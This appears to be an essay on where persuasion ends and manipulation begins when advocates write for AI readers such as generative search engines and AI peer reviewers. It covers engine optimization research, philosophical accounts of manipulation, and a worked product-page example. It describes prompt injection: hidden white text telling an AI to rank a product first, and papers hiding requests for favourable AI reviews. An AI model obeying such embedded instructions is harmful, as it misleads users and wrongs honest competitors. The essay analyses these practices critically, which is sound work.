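# Persuasion and Manipulation of AI Readers: Where the Line Falls

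## AI readers and the people who write for them

An AI reader is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) that reads what people have written in order to rank, recommend, summarise or grade it for a user, such as a shopper, an employer or a journal editor. Users often skip the texts themselves, or read only the few the model ranks highest, so they rely on its verdict. The people who write the texts know this. A shop whose product page leads a chatbot to recommend its product makes sales it would otherwise have lost, and it can rewrite the page as often as it likes. Some ways of writing for an AI reader are ordinary advocacy, like that in an advertisement or job application, while others exploit the reader. The line between them is hard to place because both consist of putting words on a page in the hope of a better verdict.

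The most familiar job of an AI reader is answering questions from web pages. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) cites Google's chief executive as saying that its Gemini app alone has reached 1 billion users. Many of the questions are about things to buy. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from clicks in AI services were up 91% on Cyber Monday 2026 from the year before. Some assistants can also make purchases, including Meta's Muse, which features in *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), a report from the American public-radio business programme Marketplace. An analyst told the programme that most shoppers still press the buy button themselves.

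Other AI readers work on documents that people give them. An employer can ask a model which twenty of several hundred job applicants deserve an interview, and a conference reviewer can ask one to grade a submitted paper. AI developers also have models grade other models' answers, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge", because human graders could not keep up with the volume. In *Must Read*, a survey of research on persuasion and computers, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) point out that these grades lose their value if persuasive wording can sway the grading model. But they don't want models to be impossible to sway, since people often need them to take guidance.

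### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT or Gemini for a good air purifier for a small bedroom. Both can work as generative search engines, which retrieve pages from the web, rerank them, and have a language model write one answer from them, with citations. A page can be dropped at any of these three steps.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews tests by Schulte and colleagues in which ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of trials. In those cases the answer comes from the model's training, and current product pages can't change it. When an engine does search, it seldom uses the user's own words, so people who write for these engines are mostly writing for queries that no user typed. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to the small models behind two commercial engines and recorded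 the searches. ChatGPT's model broke each question into about four short queries, and 28% of the queries contained a brand that the user had not mentioned. Asking the same question twice on one day produced almost entirely different queries.

Retrieval is a coarse first pass over a large index. BM25, an old and still common method, scores a page by the words it shares with the query, giving more credit for rare words and correcting for length. A newer method turns the query and each page into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the pages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In the reranking step, a second model takes the question together with each remaining passage and scores how well they fit, and only the top few go on. A language model then writes the answer from those. In some engines, such as the design that *Assessing Attack Surfaces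 in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes, a model first condenses each page, and the final answer draws on the summaries.

A page's chance of a citation is therefore a product of chances, which Martinez writes out roughly like this:

P(cited) = P(a search runs) × P(the search finds the page, if it runs) × P(the answer cites the page, if found)

A rewrite can raise one of these factors and lower another. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *SAGEO Arena*, using a complete engine they built over 171,003 web pages. They took pages that had already reached the writing step, had a model rewrite them in ten ways proposed in earlier research, put them back into the index and ran the same questions again. Rewriting the body text cut a page's presence among the first 20 search results by 9% on average. Much of the drop came from changes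 in vocabulary. One rewrite changed "eating" to "alimentary routines", so the page no longer shared that word with the questions people ask. Rewriting only the title, headings, page description and machine-readable labels raised presence by 22%, because these short fields are dense with the words of the topic. At the reranking step, pages ranked higher when they answered the question in the opening paragraphs, and lower when the same answer was moved further down. In 5.8% of cases the page slid from tenth place to eleventh at this step, which excluded it entirely because the writing model received only ten pages.

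The design of the experiment makes rewriting look somewhat worse than it may be in practice. Every page started in the top ten after reranking, so at that step pages could drop out but none could get in. The engine also retrieved pages by BM25, which matches shared words. When Kim and colleagues switched to retrieval by meaning, the average loss in the search results shrank from 9% to 2%, and Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's own ranking follows meaning more than shared words. Rewriting doesn't always hurt a page under BM25, either. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested the rewriting system AgentGEO on a BM25 index. In one setting, the search found the page in 67.4% of trials, up from 51.7%, and the answer cited it in 59.8%, up from 43.6%.

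Researchers have mostly studied the writing step. In 2023 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, the top five Google results for each of a large set of questions, with one of the five rewritten. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted so that earlier passages count for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Marketers turned this relative gain of about 41% into a general promise of "up to 40%" more visibility. Martinez objects that the model had already been given the page, so the figure doesn't show whether a search would have found it. This objection doesn't apply to a job application or a submitted paper, which reaches the model without a search and goes straight to the step where Aggarwal and colleagues measured the effect of wording.

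Much of what determines whether an AI cites a page on the open web is outside the writer's control. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT's searches returned 26 pages per question on average, and its answers cited 3. How often the engine retrieved a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while the pages' measured properties explained 2.8%. Some of that 32% reflects wording indirectly, since a page that is closer in meaning to the engine's queries tends to rank higher, but this closeness explains only a little of the ranking.

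Source position and brand names also affected the answers. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it was listed first and in 43% when it was listed last, while Gemini's model showed no such effect. One product profile reached ChatGPT's top three in 80% of answers under one brand name and in 39% under another, despite identical product facts and a note in the prompt that the names were random. A marketing professor told Marketplace that bots are typically more consistent and rational than human shoppers, which may hold for banner ads and impulse buying but is harder to reconcile with the effect of brand names on rankings.

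### SEO and GEO

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing web pages so that they rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO), a term from the 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, means changing content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or recommend it. The aim of GEO is a mention in an answer that the user may accept as it stands, rather than a place in a list that the user would look through. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026), an article for the advertising trade site PPC Land, says the work includes adding statistics, quotations and sources to the page, winning reviews and coverage on other sites that AI systems draw on, and making technical changes such as letting in the AI companies' crawlers. Firms now sell this work as a service.

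People disagree about whether GEO is a new craft. Google tells website owners that established SEO practices remain relevant to its AI features, and Practical Ecommerce's *Google Says AI Optimization Is Just SEO* quotes the company as saying that optimizing for them is "still SEO". Chen and Koudas's measurements do not fit this view well. They found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT's searches returned were absent from Google's top 50 for the same queries, as were 93% of the pages Gemini cited, even though Gemini searches through Google.

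One piece of old advice still holds, which is to answer the question people ask in words close to theirs. Among pages on the same website, a paragraph that matched the questions better by one standard deviation was associated with 15.5% more citations. The question-and-answer blocks and summary boxes that GEO advisers recommend showed no reliable effect in the same comparison. They had looked effective only because websites that engines often cite for other reasons also tend to use them.

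### User, AI reader and advocate

*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks ChatGPT which office chair is best. The platform aims to give her a helpful answer. A retailer called ErgoChair wants to sell her a chair and has hired a GEO firm to get its products into that answer. The retailer and the firm want the same outcome, so both can be called advocates. An advocate is the author of a text who gains if the AI reader's verdict is favourable. Job applicants and scientists who submit papers are also advocates in this sense.

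The user and the advocate have the same interests when the advocate's product is the best choice. If a purifier is the best one for a small bedroom, an AI reader that does its job will recommend it, which benefits both the user and the maker. A page that clearly states the noise level helps everyone. When the purifier is second best, the user would rather hear about the better rival, but the maker still wants the sale and earns as much from a recommendation won by wording as from one won by a better filter. The recommended product may not even exist. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who made up a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

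The AI reader has nothing to buy or sell, so its "interest" is shorthand for the task it was built to do, which is to serve the user. The user, however, cannot easily check its work. Alice sees an answer and perhaps three links, but not the pages that the search found and the answer left out. If she asks why this chair came first, the explanation comes from the same closed system as the recommendation. Wen and colleagues regard this as a loss of what they call contestability, the ability of the people affected to understand and challenge a choice.

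Sellers have good reason to care about that choice. According to Adobe, visits from AI services on Cyber Monday 2026 ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits, up from 17% a year earlier. It is unclear from these figures how much of the lead comes from AI recommendations and how much from the likelihood that people who ask an AI about purifiers already mean to buy one. That distinction may hardly matter to a company deciding where to spend its marketing money. Advocates also compete with each other for limited room in an answer. According to Rijo, when Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five competing pages at once, the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1% in visibility and the first-ranked page lost 30.3%.

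### Six versions of one product page

Imagine a small company that makes an air purifier. It suits rooms of up to 30 square metres, runs at 28 decibels on its lowest setting and needs a $40 filter every six months. An independent laboratory has tested it. One of its two main rivals takes cheaper filters, and the other handles larger rooms. The company drafts six versions of its product page, each meant to get AI readers to recommend the purifier to people who ask for a bedroom model.

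- Version A is plain. It gives the room size, the noise level and the cost of filters in two paragraphs of ordinary prose.
- Version B puts the same information under clear headings, such as "How loud is it at night?", and adds the laboratory's real result: the purifier removed 95% of the smoke particles from a closed test room in 25 minutes.
- Version C contains the facts of version A and no others, in a more confident tone. "Runs at 28 decibels" becomes "delivers the quiet that a bedroom demands: just 28 decibels".
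- Version D adds a comparison with the two rivals to version A. It reports, correctly, that the purifier is quieter than one and cheaper than the other. It leaves out the rivals' cheaper filters and larger rooms.
- Version E adds a quotation to version A, in which a lung specialist calls the purifier the best she has tested. The company made up both the specialist and her words.
- Version F looks exactly like version A to a human visitor. In white letters on the white background it also carries a sentence for machines, which tells any AI assistant to rank this purifier first.

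All six pages reach the AI reader in the same way. As Martinez observes, helpful rewrites and hidden instructions both work by changing the text that the engine takes in, so we can't tell them apart by how they reach the reader. Suppose the user who asked about purifiers could compare the six pages side by side, knew how the company had written each one, and didn't mind that the company wants to sell its product. Which of the six would that user object to, and why?

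## What manipulation is, and whether a machine can be its target

Most users would probably object to version E, with its invented specialist, and to version F, with its hidden sentence, while few would mind A or B. Explaining the difference requires an account of manipulation, and philosophers have not settled on one. They mostly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can examine for themselves, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about how it differs.

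The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) starts with Irving, who has tried and failed to give Tonya reasons for doing what he wants. He has ten other tactics available, including charming her, exaggerating the advantages of his plan, making her feel guilty, nagging her and threatening to sulk. People would ordinarily call most of these manipulation, so an account of manipulation should cover them without also covering honest argument. Nearly all the cases in this literature involve one person influencing another, often face to face. A product page has fewer means of influence than Irving, and some accounts of manipulation fit it better than others.

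### Bypassing reason

A common idea is that manipulation changes what people do without engaging their reason at all. The best case for this idea is subliminal advertising as popular culture portrays it, where a message too brief to notice makes the audience want a Coke. Real subliminal messages are probably much weaker, but if they worked this way, few people would hesitate to call them manipulative.

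Hardly anything else qualifies, however, and none of Irving's tactics do, because none cuts out Tonya's deliberation completely. Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) describes a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. He manipulates them, but his plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer from the quotations that he is like them. A written text can hardly ever be manipulative in the strict sense, because it usually has no effect until someone reads and understands it.

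Defenders of the idea can relax it so that any non-rational influence counts as manipulation, but then it covers too much. People dress up for job interviews, although a good suit is little evidence of what they are like on an ordinary working day. Anti-smoking campaigns use graphic pictures that give smokers no new information. Few people would call either manipulative. The more confident tone in version C of the purifier page is much like the interview suit, yet the broader definition would count it as manipulation, along with most advertising.

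### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

One of Gorin's cases fits this definition well. A ninety-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor does not intend to provide. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, when he could have said, just as truthfully, that 90% do. She decides that the treatment is too risky, without realizing that his choice of number made the difference. A page can frame its figures in the same way, so on this account a text can manipulate without containing a false sentence.

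The standard counterexample is nagging. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times in a week hides neither the method nor the aim. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open, and people call all of these manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that those who guilt-trip openly have usually tried to hide it and failed, which would make theirs a failed attempt at manipulation. This may be true of some guilt trips, but the teenager never tried to hide anything, and the nagging works on a parent who sees exactly what is going on. Other philosophers look for concealment in the manipulator's motive. That fits false friends such as Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who destroys Othello while posing as his loyal adviser, but not the teenager, who plainly wants the phone. So manipulation does not have to be hidden, although hiding something may still be good evidence of it.

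When an AI reads a page on a user's behalf, an influence can be hidden from one of them and open to the other. The language model can read the white sentence in version F and tell what the company wants, but a human visitor misses it. However, a user who asks a chatbot about purifiers doesn't see the headings of version B either, or anything else on the pages behind the answer. The last part of the definition separates the two versions. A user who wondered about the recommendation could open version B and find everything the model had read, but would still miss the white sentence after opening version F. Version C falls somewhere between them, since anyone can see its confident tone but nobody can tell from the page whether the tone swayed the model.

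### Trickery

On another family of accounts, manipulators trick people into some kind of mistake. Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Anne Barnhill added in 2014 that the lapse is typically against the target's own interest. Claudia Mills gave a narrower version in 1995, in which a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Iago is the best example for all three accounts, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unfounded suspicions and an unjustified rage.

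This account applies easily to writing. Version E is trickery on any interpretation, because the company made up a testimonial and presents it as a medical opinion. Version D draws attention to the two comparisons that favor the purifier, so it might fall short of the standard for attention even though everything in it is true. Version F is slightly odd because the sentence "rank this first" contains no reason, and it can work only if the model treats a seller's wish as if it were relevant to which purifier is best.

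The philosophers in this camp disagree about whether manipulators must know that their reasons are bad. Mills holds that they must, while others require only that the reasons be bad. Suppose a marketing firm copies a false noise figure from its client in good faith. On Mills's view the firm has manipulated nobody, but on the other view it may have done so without knowing. An AI reader can sometimes check the figure, but it cannot find out what the firm knew.

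Open pressure is the main difficulty for trickery accounts of manipulation. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. If he means it, she has no false belief about her situation and her alarm is entirely appropriate, but he is still clearly manipulating her.

### Pressure

Mark's behaviour is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of this sort in a 1986 book on informed consent in medicine. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, though it would be awkward. He remains unconvinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

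Pressure accounts cover nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, but they miss quiet misdirection, which trickery accounts do cover, because it involves no pressure. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that it is one way to manipulate. A web page is poorly suited to applying pressure, since it can't sulk or detect whether the reader has given in. But its text can still include pleas or threats, such as a warning that any assistant which leaves out the advertised purifier will be responsible for children's asthma attacks. A human reader would recognise that as a guilt trip. Experiments are needed to find out whether it influences a language model, and it could do so without the model feeling any guilt.

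Noggle has since tried to bring trickery and pressure under one explanation. Under his Mistake Account, published in 2025, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure produces an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgement. The parent who finally buys the phone, for example, still thinks it is a bad idea. The account is weaker on Faden's patient, who may sensibly judge that his relationship with his doctor matters more than his doubts about a drug. It is practical to apply to AI readers, however, because researchers can measure a mistake such as a wrong ranking without first deciding what is going on inside the model.

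### Good reasons in the wrong hands

Mills also observed that manipulators care only about whether a reason is effective, and will use a bad one if it works better. Gorin points out that the same indifference will sometimes lead them to use good ones. In a case he calls "Trust Me", someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and, to earn your trust, spends the time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin concludes that this person was manipulating you all along, even though he gave you only good reasons and you responded to them well. If so, manipulation need not damage anyone's reasoning. Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and he holds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's ability to reason.

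Massimo Renzo's 2025 account makes damage part of the definition of manipulation. Manipulators, in his view, intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. They exploit the target's ability to reason rather than bypassing it. When Irving exaggerates the advantages of his plan, he relies on Tonya to weigh them competently. "Trust Me" seems to fall outside this definition, at least until the lie is told. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts like these still need to specify which reasons count. The reasons Tonya thinks she has may differ from those she actually has, and what is prudent for her may not be moral.

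Gorin's idea seems to make even honest advertising manipulative. Few advocates offer reasons for the reader's sake, and a company that publishes a genuine laboratory result usually does so because it expects to sell more purifiers. Klenk mentions a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine but has no concern for the goals of the people who walk past. It would be strange to call this manipulation. Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are negligent, in that showing people the reasons they have is not why they choose their method. A persuader would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons. The marketer may pass this test, since someone can insist on informing people without caring about their goals.

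Suppose the purifier company uses a tool that generates hundreds of rewrites and keeps the one that AI systems recommend most. The tool picks version B, which is clear and accurate. If the company would have published an invented testimonial just as readily had it scored higher, it fails Klenk's test, even though the published page gives readers only good reasons. A more scrupulous competitor selling the same purifier could publish an identical page and pass.

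That may well be the right judgement of the two companies, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the page. Gorin and Klenk define manipulation by the manipulator's attitude to reasons, which an AI reader can rarely observe. Definitions based on what happens to the target, such as a false belief or a wrong choice, are easier to apply to a text, but under them some cynical advocates whose pages happen to be honest don't count as manipulators.

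Some philosophers have given up on a single definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that cases of manipulation resemble one another without sharing any one essential feature, and that calling something manipulation means seeing the target as operated like a mechanism. The features that justify this comparison include a lack of transparency and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses, and most of them come in degrees. Barnhill suggests that, while the definition remains disputed, people can identify the feature of an influence that made someone call it manipulative and ask whether influence of that kind is objectionable.

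### The argument that a machine cannot be manipulated

All these accounts were made for targets with minds. A GEO firm could try to turn that into a defence of version F:

1. An influence is manipulation only if its target has beliefs or other attitudes and can respond to reasons.
2. A language model has no such attitudes and responds to no reasons. It calculates which words are likely to come next.
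3. So no text can manipulate a language model.
4. The hidden sentence in version F acts only on a language model.
5. So version F manipulates nobody.

Ordinary language gives the first premise some support. Pilots manipulate controls and surgeons manipulate instruments, but nobody thinks this wrongs the controls or the instruments. Susser and colleagues set aside this broad sense of the word, along with the manipulation of institutions and systems, to concentrate on influence over individual people's decisions. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, likewise describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something. Cohen's comparison points the same way, because it is an affront to treat a person like a mechanism but not to use an actual mechanism as one. Usage varies, though, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) refers to altering the mental states of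 "other intelligent systems (such as humans)", which leaves room for nonhuman targets, although the paper's concern is AI systems that manipulate people.

The second premise is less secure than it sounds. "Predicting words" describes what the model does at one level. That description doesn't show that the model has beliefs, but it no more rules them out than a description of firing neurons rules them out in people. Whether a language model has beliefs depends largely on what a belief is, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed. The firm's defence would be unsound even if both of these premises were true, because the fourth is false.

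### The user behind the reader

A grocer who puts a thumb on the scale cheats the customer, whether or not the scale has beliefs. In the same way, the hidden sentence in version F changes the language model's answer, and that answer leads the user to believe that this purifier came out best in a fair comparison, as the company intended.

Klenk provides a theoretical basis for this reply in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*. He separates the question of who manipulates from the question of what makes someone's behaviour manipulated, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Iago's influence wronged Othello, and this explains what Othello went on to believe and do. Othello's situation would be the same if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. Klenk is thinking of technology as the source of the influence, but the reasoning applies just as well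 when technology only passes the influence on.

The company might next argue that its purifier really is the best one for small bedrooms. Klenk's account also covers this defence. He imagines that Desdemona has in fact been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he can still complain about how he came to hold it. A user who gets the right purifier because of a hidden command has a similar complaint, even though they have lost nothing.

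The reply works less well when the user never forms a belief. Some assistants can make purchases themselves, and an employer who has a model filter job applications may never look at the ones it rejects. Joel Rudinow described something close to this in 1978. A man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She is not fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him when the police ask. The man seems to have manipulated both of them, the officer by deceiving him and the psychiatrist by exploiting the rules that bound her. Philosophers often call the second kind situational manipulation, though Mills would rather not use the word for it. An employer who has committed to interviewing whomever the model selects is in much the same position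 as the psychiatrist. The applicant has changed her situation, and she has grounds to object whether or not this counts as manipulation.

### Reasons without a mind

A more ambitious reply is that the target doesn't need a mind in any deep sense. Gorin characterises the rational capacities by what they allow agents to do, such as weigh options against criteria and adjust to new information. An AI reader does much of this, or something that looks the same from outside. If told that the bedroom is for a baby, it will usually give more weight to the noise level. On a functional reading, that is enough to make it a possible target of manipulation. A reason for an AI reader is then a fact that bears on the user's question, and manipulating the reader means intentionally pushing its verdict away from what such facts support.

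Read this way, Renzo's account avoids the objection that it leaves the relevant reasons unspecified. People have many purposes and may be confused about all of them, but an AI reader has an assigned task, and the relevant reasons are those that bear on it. The functional reading also suggests an experiment in which we keep every relevant fact the same, change something that should make no difference, and see whether the verdict changes. Chen and Koudas's brand-name test did this. Nobody was manipulating the model, but the result exposes a weakness that an advocate could exploit.

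The functional reading may count too many things as manipulation. A thermostat responds to the temperature of the room, and someone who holds an ice cube against it makes the heating come on when no one needs it. This is manipulation at most in the sense that a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane. A defender can reply that a thermostat responds only to temperature, while an AI reader responds to the meaning of almost any sentence, so describing the AI reader in terms of reasons helps explain and predict its errors. That is a fair answer, but it does not give anyone a moral complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of what makes it wrong, and the functional reading helps only with the first. The explanation of why it is wrong to mislead an AI reader probably involves the user.

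### Changing the concept

A third group of replies would have philosophers revise the concept of manipulation, as they have already begun to do for the opposite case, in which a machine manipulates people. Most accounts require a manipulator with intentions, or at least some attitude towards the target, and it is doubtful that a recommendation algorithm has either. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a plain-language version of a paper by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, imagines an Instagram algorithm that an engineer built to show people videos they would find interesting. The algorithm learns that extremist propaganda keeps everybody watching, whether they like it or are appalled by it. The engineer never intended this, yet the algorithm seems to manipulate its users.

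Dropping intention from the definition without replacing it would make the definition too broad. The essay describes Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger who looks very much like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. Seeing the stranger affects Daniel in a way that bypasses his reason, but the stranger has not manipulated him. The algorithm is different because it shows propaganda partly because propaganda has this effect on people, whereas the stranger's face has nothing to do with Daniel. So the essay counts a feature as manipulative if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and is there partly for that reason.

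This condition is useful for judging web pages that no human wrote. When a rewriting tool tests hundreds of versions and keeps the one that scores best, perhaps no one intended any particular phrase. If the winning version has a confident tone because that tone sways AI readers regardless of the facts, the tone satisfies the second half of the condition. The same tone doesn't satisfy it on a page whose author simply writes confidently. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney goes further in one respect, arguing that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

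Graff (2025) resists these revisions in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, arguing that the standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, that many cases of algorithmic curation involve neither, and that the moral problem with those cases therefore needs a different analysis. This caution applies more strongly when the target is a machine. When Pepp and colleagues drop the requirement that the manipulator has an intention, the target is still a person whose choices someone ought to protect. If we drop the requirement that the target has a mind, there is no such person unless someone is using the machine, and the ordinary concept already covers much of what happens to that user. Engineers will keep saying that a text manipulates an AI reader, and there is no harm in that, but the phrase is best understood functionally, as a description of how the text works.

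### Who is wronged

The user has the clearest complaint. If a hidden sentence gets the second-best purifier recommended, the user pays for a worse product. But a user who happens to get the best one can also object, so harm cannot be the whole explanation. Susser and colleagues think the deeper wrong is a loss of autonomy, because manipulation interferes with people's ability to make and understand their own decisions. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. A shopper who follows a rigged recommendation still chooses freely in one sense, but relies on false information about the result of the comparison. Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to define autonomy.

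Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong as such, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. If she is correct, we can say what is wrong with version E without deciding whether anyone was manipulated, since the company deceived people about what a doctor thinks. Her view depends on which rights people have, and the right that version F infringes is harder to name. A right not to have others secretly interfere with one's chosen adviser seems a reasonable candidate. People would claim that right against a company that slipped notes to their financial adviser.

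Competitors can also be wronged without being manipulated. A company that uses a trick to get its purifier recommended takes the place of a rival that may have deserved it, and an applicant who hides text in a CV can take an interview from another applicant. The losing competitors never read the manipulative text and acquire no false beliefs from it. Their complaint is about unfair competition, and it is valid even if the user is happy with the result.

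None of this makes every manipulative text wrong, all things considered. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in all cases of manipulation. Patricia Greenspan has noted that people defend manipulation as a tool for those who cannot get what they need openly. A job applicant might use this defense for manipulating a screening model that rejects good candidates because their careers are unusual. The defense has some force against the employer who installed the model, but much less against the other applicants, who face the same model and did nothing to deserve a lower ranking.

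An AI reader could itself be a victim of manipulation if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Whether any language model has interests remains an open question. If one did, text that bullies or threatens it might be wrong even when the user got an accurate answer and lost nothing. Klenk suggests that manipulation becomes less acceptable as the other party becomes more of an agent, which is why parents owe a teenager more explanation than a toddler. A sufficiently agent-like reader would presumably be owed more than a simple device. Advocates could also start to bribe a reader that has interests by offering it favours, and users would need some protection against that.

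If the AI reader were conscious and had feelings, the user would have the same complaint about versions E and F. An invented specialist would be no better as evidence, and a shopper who received a rigged recommendation would be no better off. Versions A and B would be just as acceptable as before, because the reader's interests would not entitle it to object to honest facts that make its work harder or its first answer look foolish.

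## Hidden text and instructions addressed to the AI

Most people would call the white sentence in version F of the purifier page manipulation, but it is less obvious which feature makes it so. Human visitors can't see the sentence. It is also an embedded instruction, meaning text placed in a document to direct the AI reader rather than inform it. And the company wants an undeserved verdict. These features don't always occur together. In scientific peer review, both authors and conference organisers have hidden instructions in papers, and these cases combine the features in different ways.

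### Papers that asked for good reviews

Some peer reviewers, the researchers who judge whether a conference or journal should accept a paper, now give the paper to a chatbot and submit what it writes, often against the rules. In *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traced the idea of exploiting this weakness to a Twitter post of November 2024 and a paper that Rui Ye and colleagues released the following month. Both were meant to expose the weakness, not to profit from it.

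In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported that 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv contained hidden requests for favourable AI reviews. The papers were mostly in computer science, and their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such papers through similar searches. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The remaining three set out the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

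The true number is probably higher. Authors could hide a request in the copy that goes to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly, so Lin's searches could catch only those who forgot to delete it. Much of the wording was nearly identical across papers, which suggests that authors copied it from one another.

A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, told Nikkei Asia that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw its paper. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". On this view, the text is a trap that does nothing unless a reviewer breaks the rules. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), an anonymous post on the Blog of the APA, makes the same case, comparing the hidden text to hot sauce put in one's own lunch to catch a thieving colleague. The post's author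 believed that an AI had written the review that led to an earlier paper's rejection. The reviewer had not answered follow-up questions, and the editors had not brought in another reviewer.

The grievance may well be genuine, but the hidden text makes a very poor trap, because a favourable review looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. An author who receives one also has no motive to report it. Lin points out that an author who only wanted to catch AI use could have planted a neutral or absurd instruction, such as one to review a different paper. The anonymous author admitted to not having thought of that. Unlike hot sauce, which hurts the thief, this instruction leaves the lazy reviewer unpunished and rewards the author at the expense of other authors competing for places at the conference.

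### Bribery, collusion and the 2026 rules

*Publication Ethics*, a page from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), says in a statement added on 11 July 2025 that hiding text to get a favourable review from a model is scientific misconduct. It rejects the defence that ICML had banned AI-written reviews that year, so the text would never have affected a reviewer who obeyed the rules. An author who offers a bribe also commits misconduct, it argues, even though reviewers aren't allowed to accept bribes. The organisers had found a handful of papers with such text among those they had already accepted. They let the acceptances stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but they reported the cases to the conference's oversight committee.

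The bribery analogy is sound in that somebody else's breach of a rule doesn't excuse your own, but a reviewer who takes a bribe knows what the author wants, while a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may not know that it contains a request. The 2026 policy of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has the same problem. It treats a hidden request that produces a positive review as collusion between author and reviewer, and an unsuccessful one as attempted collusion. Collusion usually requires an agreement, but this author and reviewer may never have been in contact. ICLR reasons that reviewers are responsible for whatever they submit, including a model's response to a request they never saw. That rule is fair, but what happened is closer to the author secretly passing instructions to the reviewer's assistant than to collusion.

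For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, which it defines as inserting specially crafted text into a paper to manipulate language models, "for instance, to obtain a favorable review". The penalty can extend to every paper submitted by any of the authors, whether or not they knew about the text. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn heads of research groups about this in particular, since they are often authors on many papers. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also prohibits prompt injection in its handbook, along with "other attempts to manipulate reviewing" (NeurIPS, 2026).

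The practice continued after the scandal. When Lin searched in July 2025, he found no examples in published, peer-reviewed papers. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) reported that such requests had reached published papers. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes one of them, from a biomechanics journal. Taylor & Francis retracted the paper after its authors confirmed that they had inserted the instructions.

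### How far the instructions move AI reviewers

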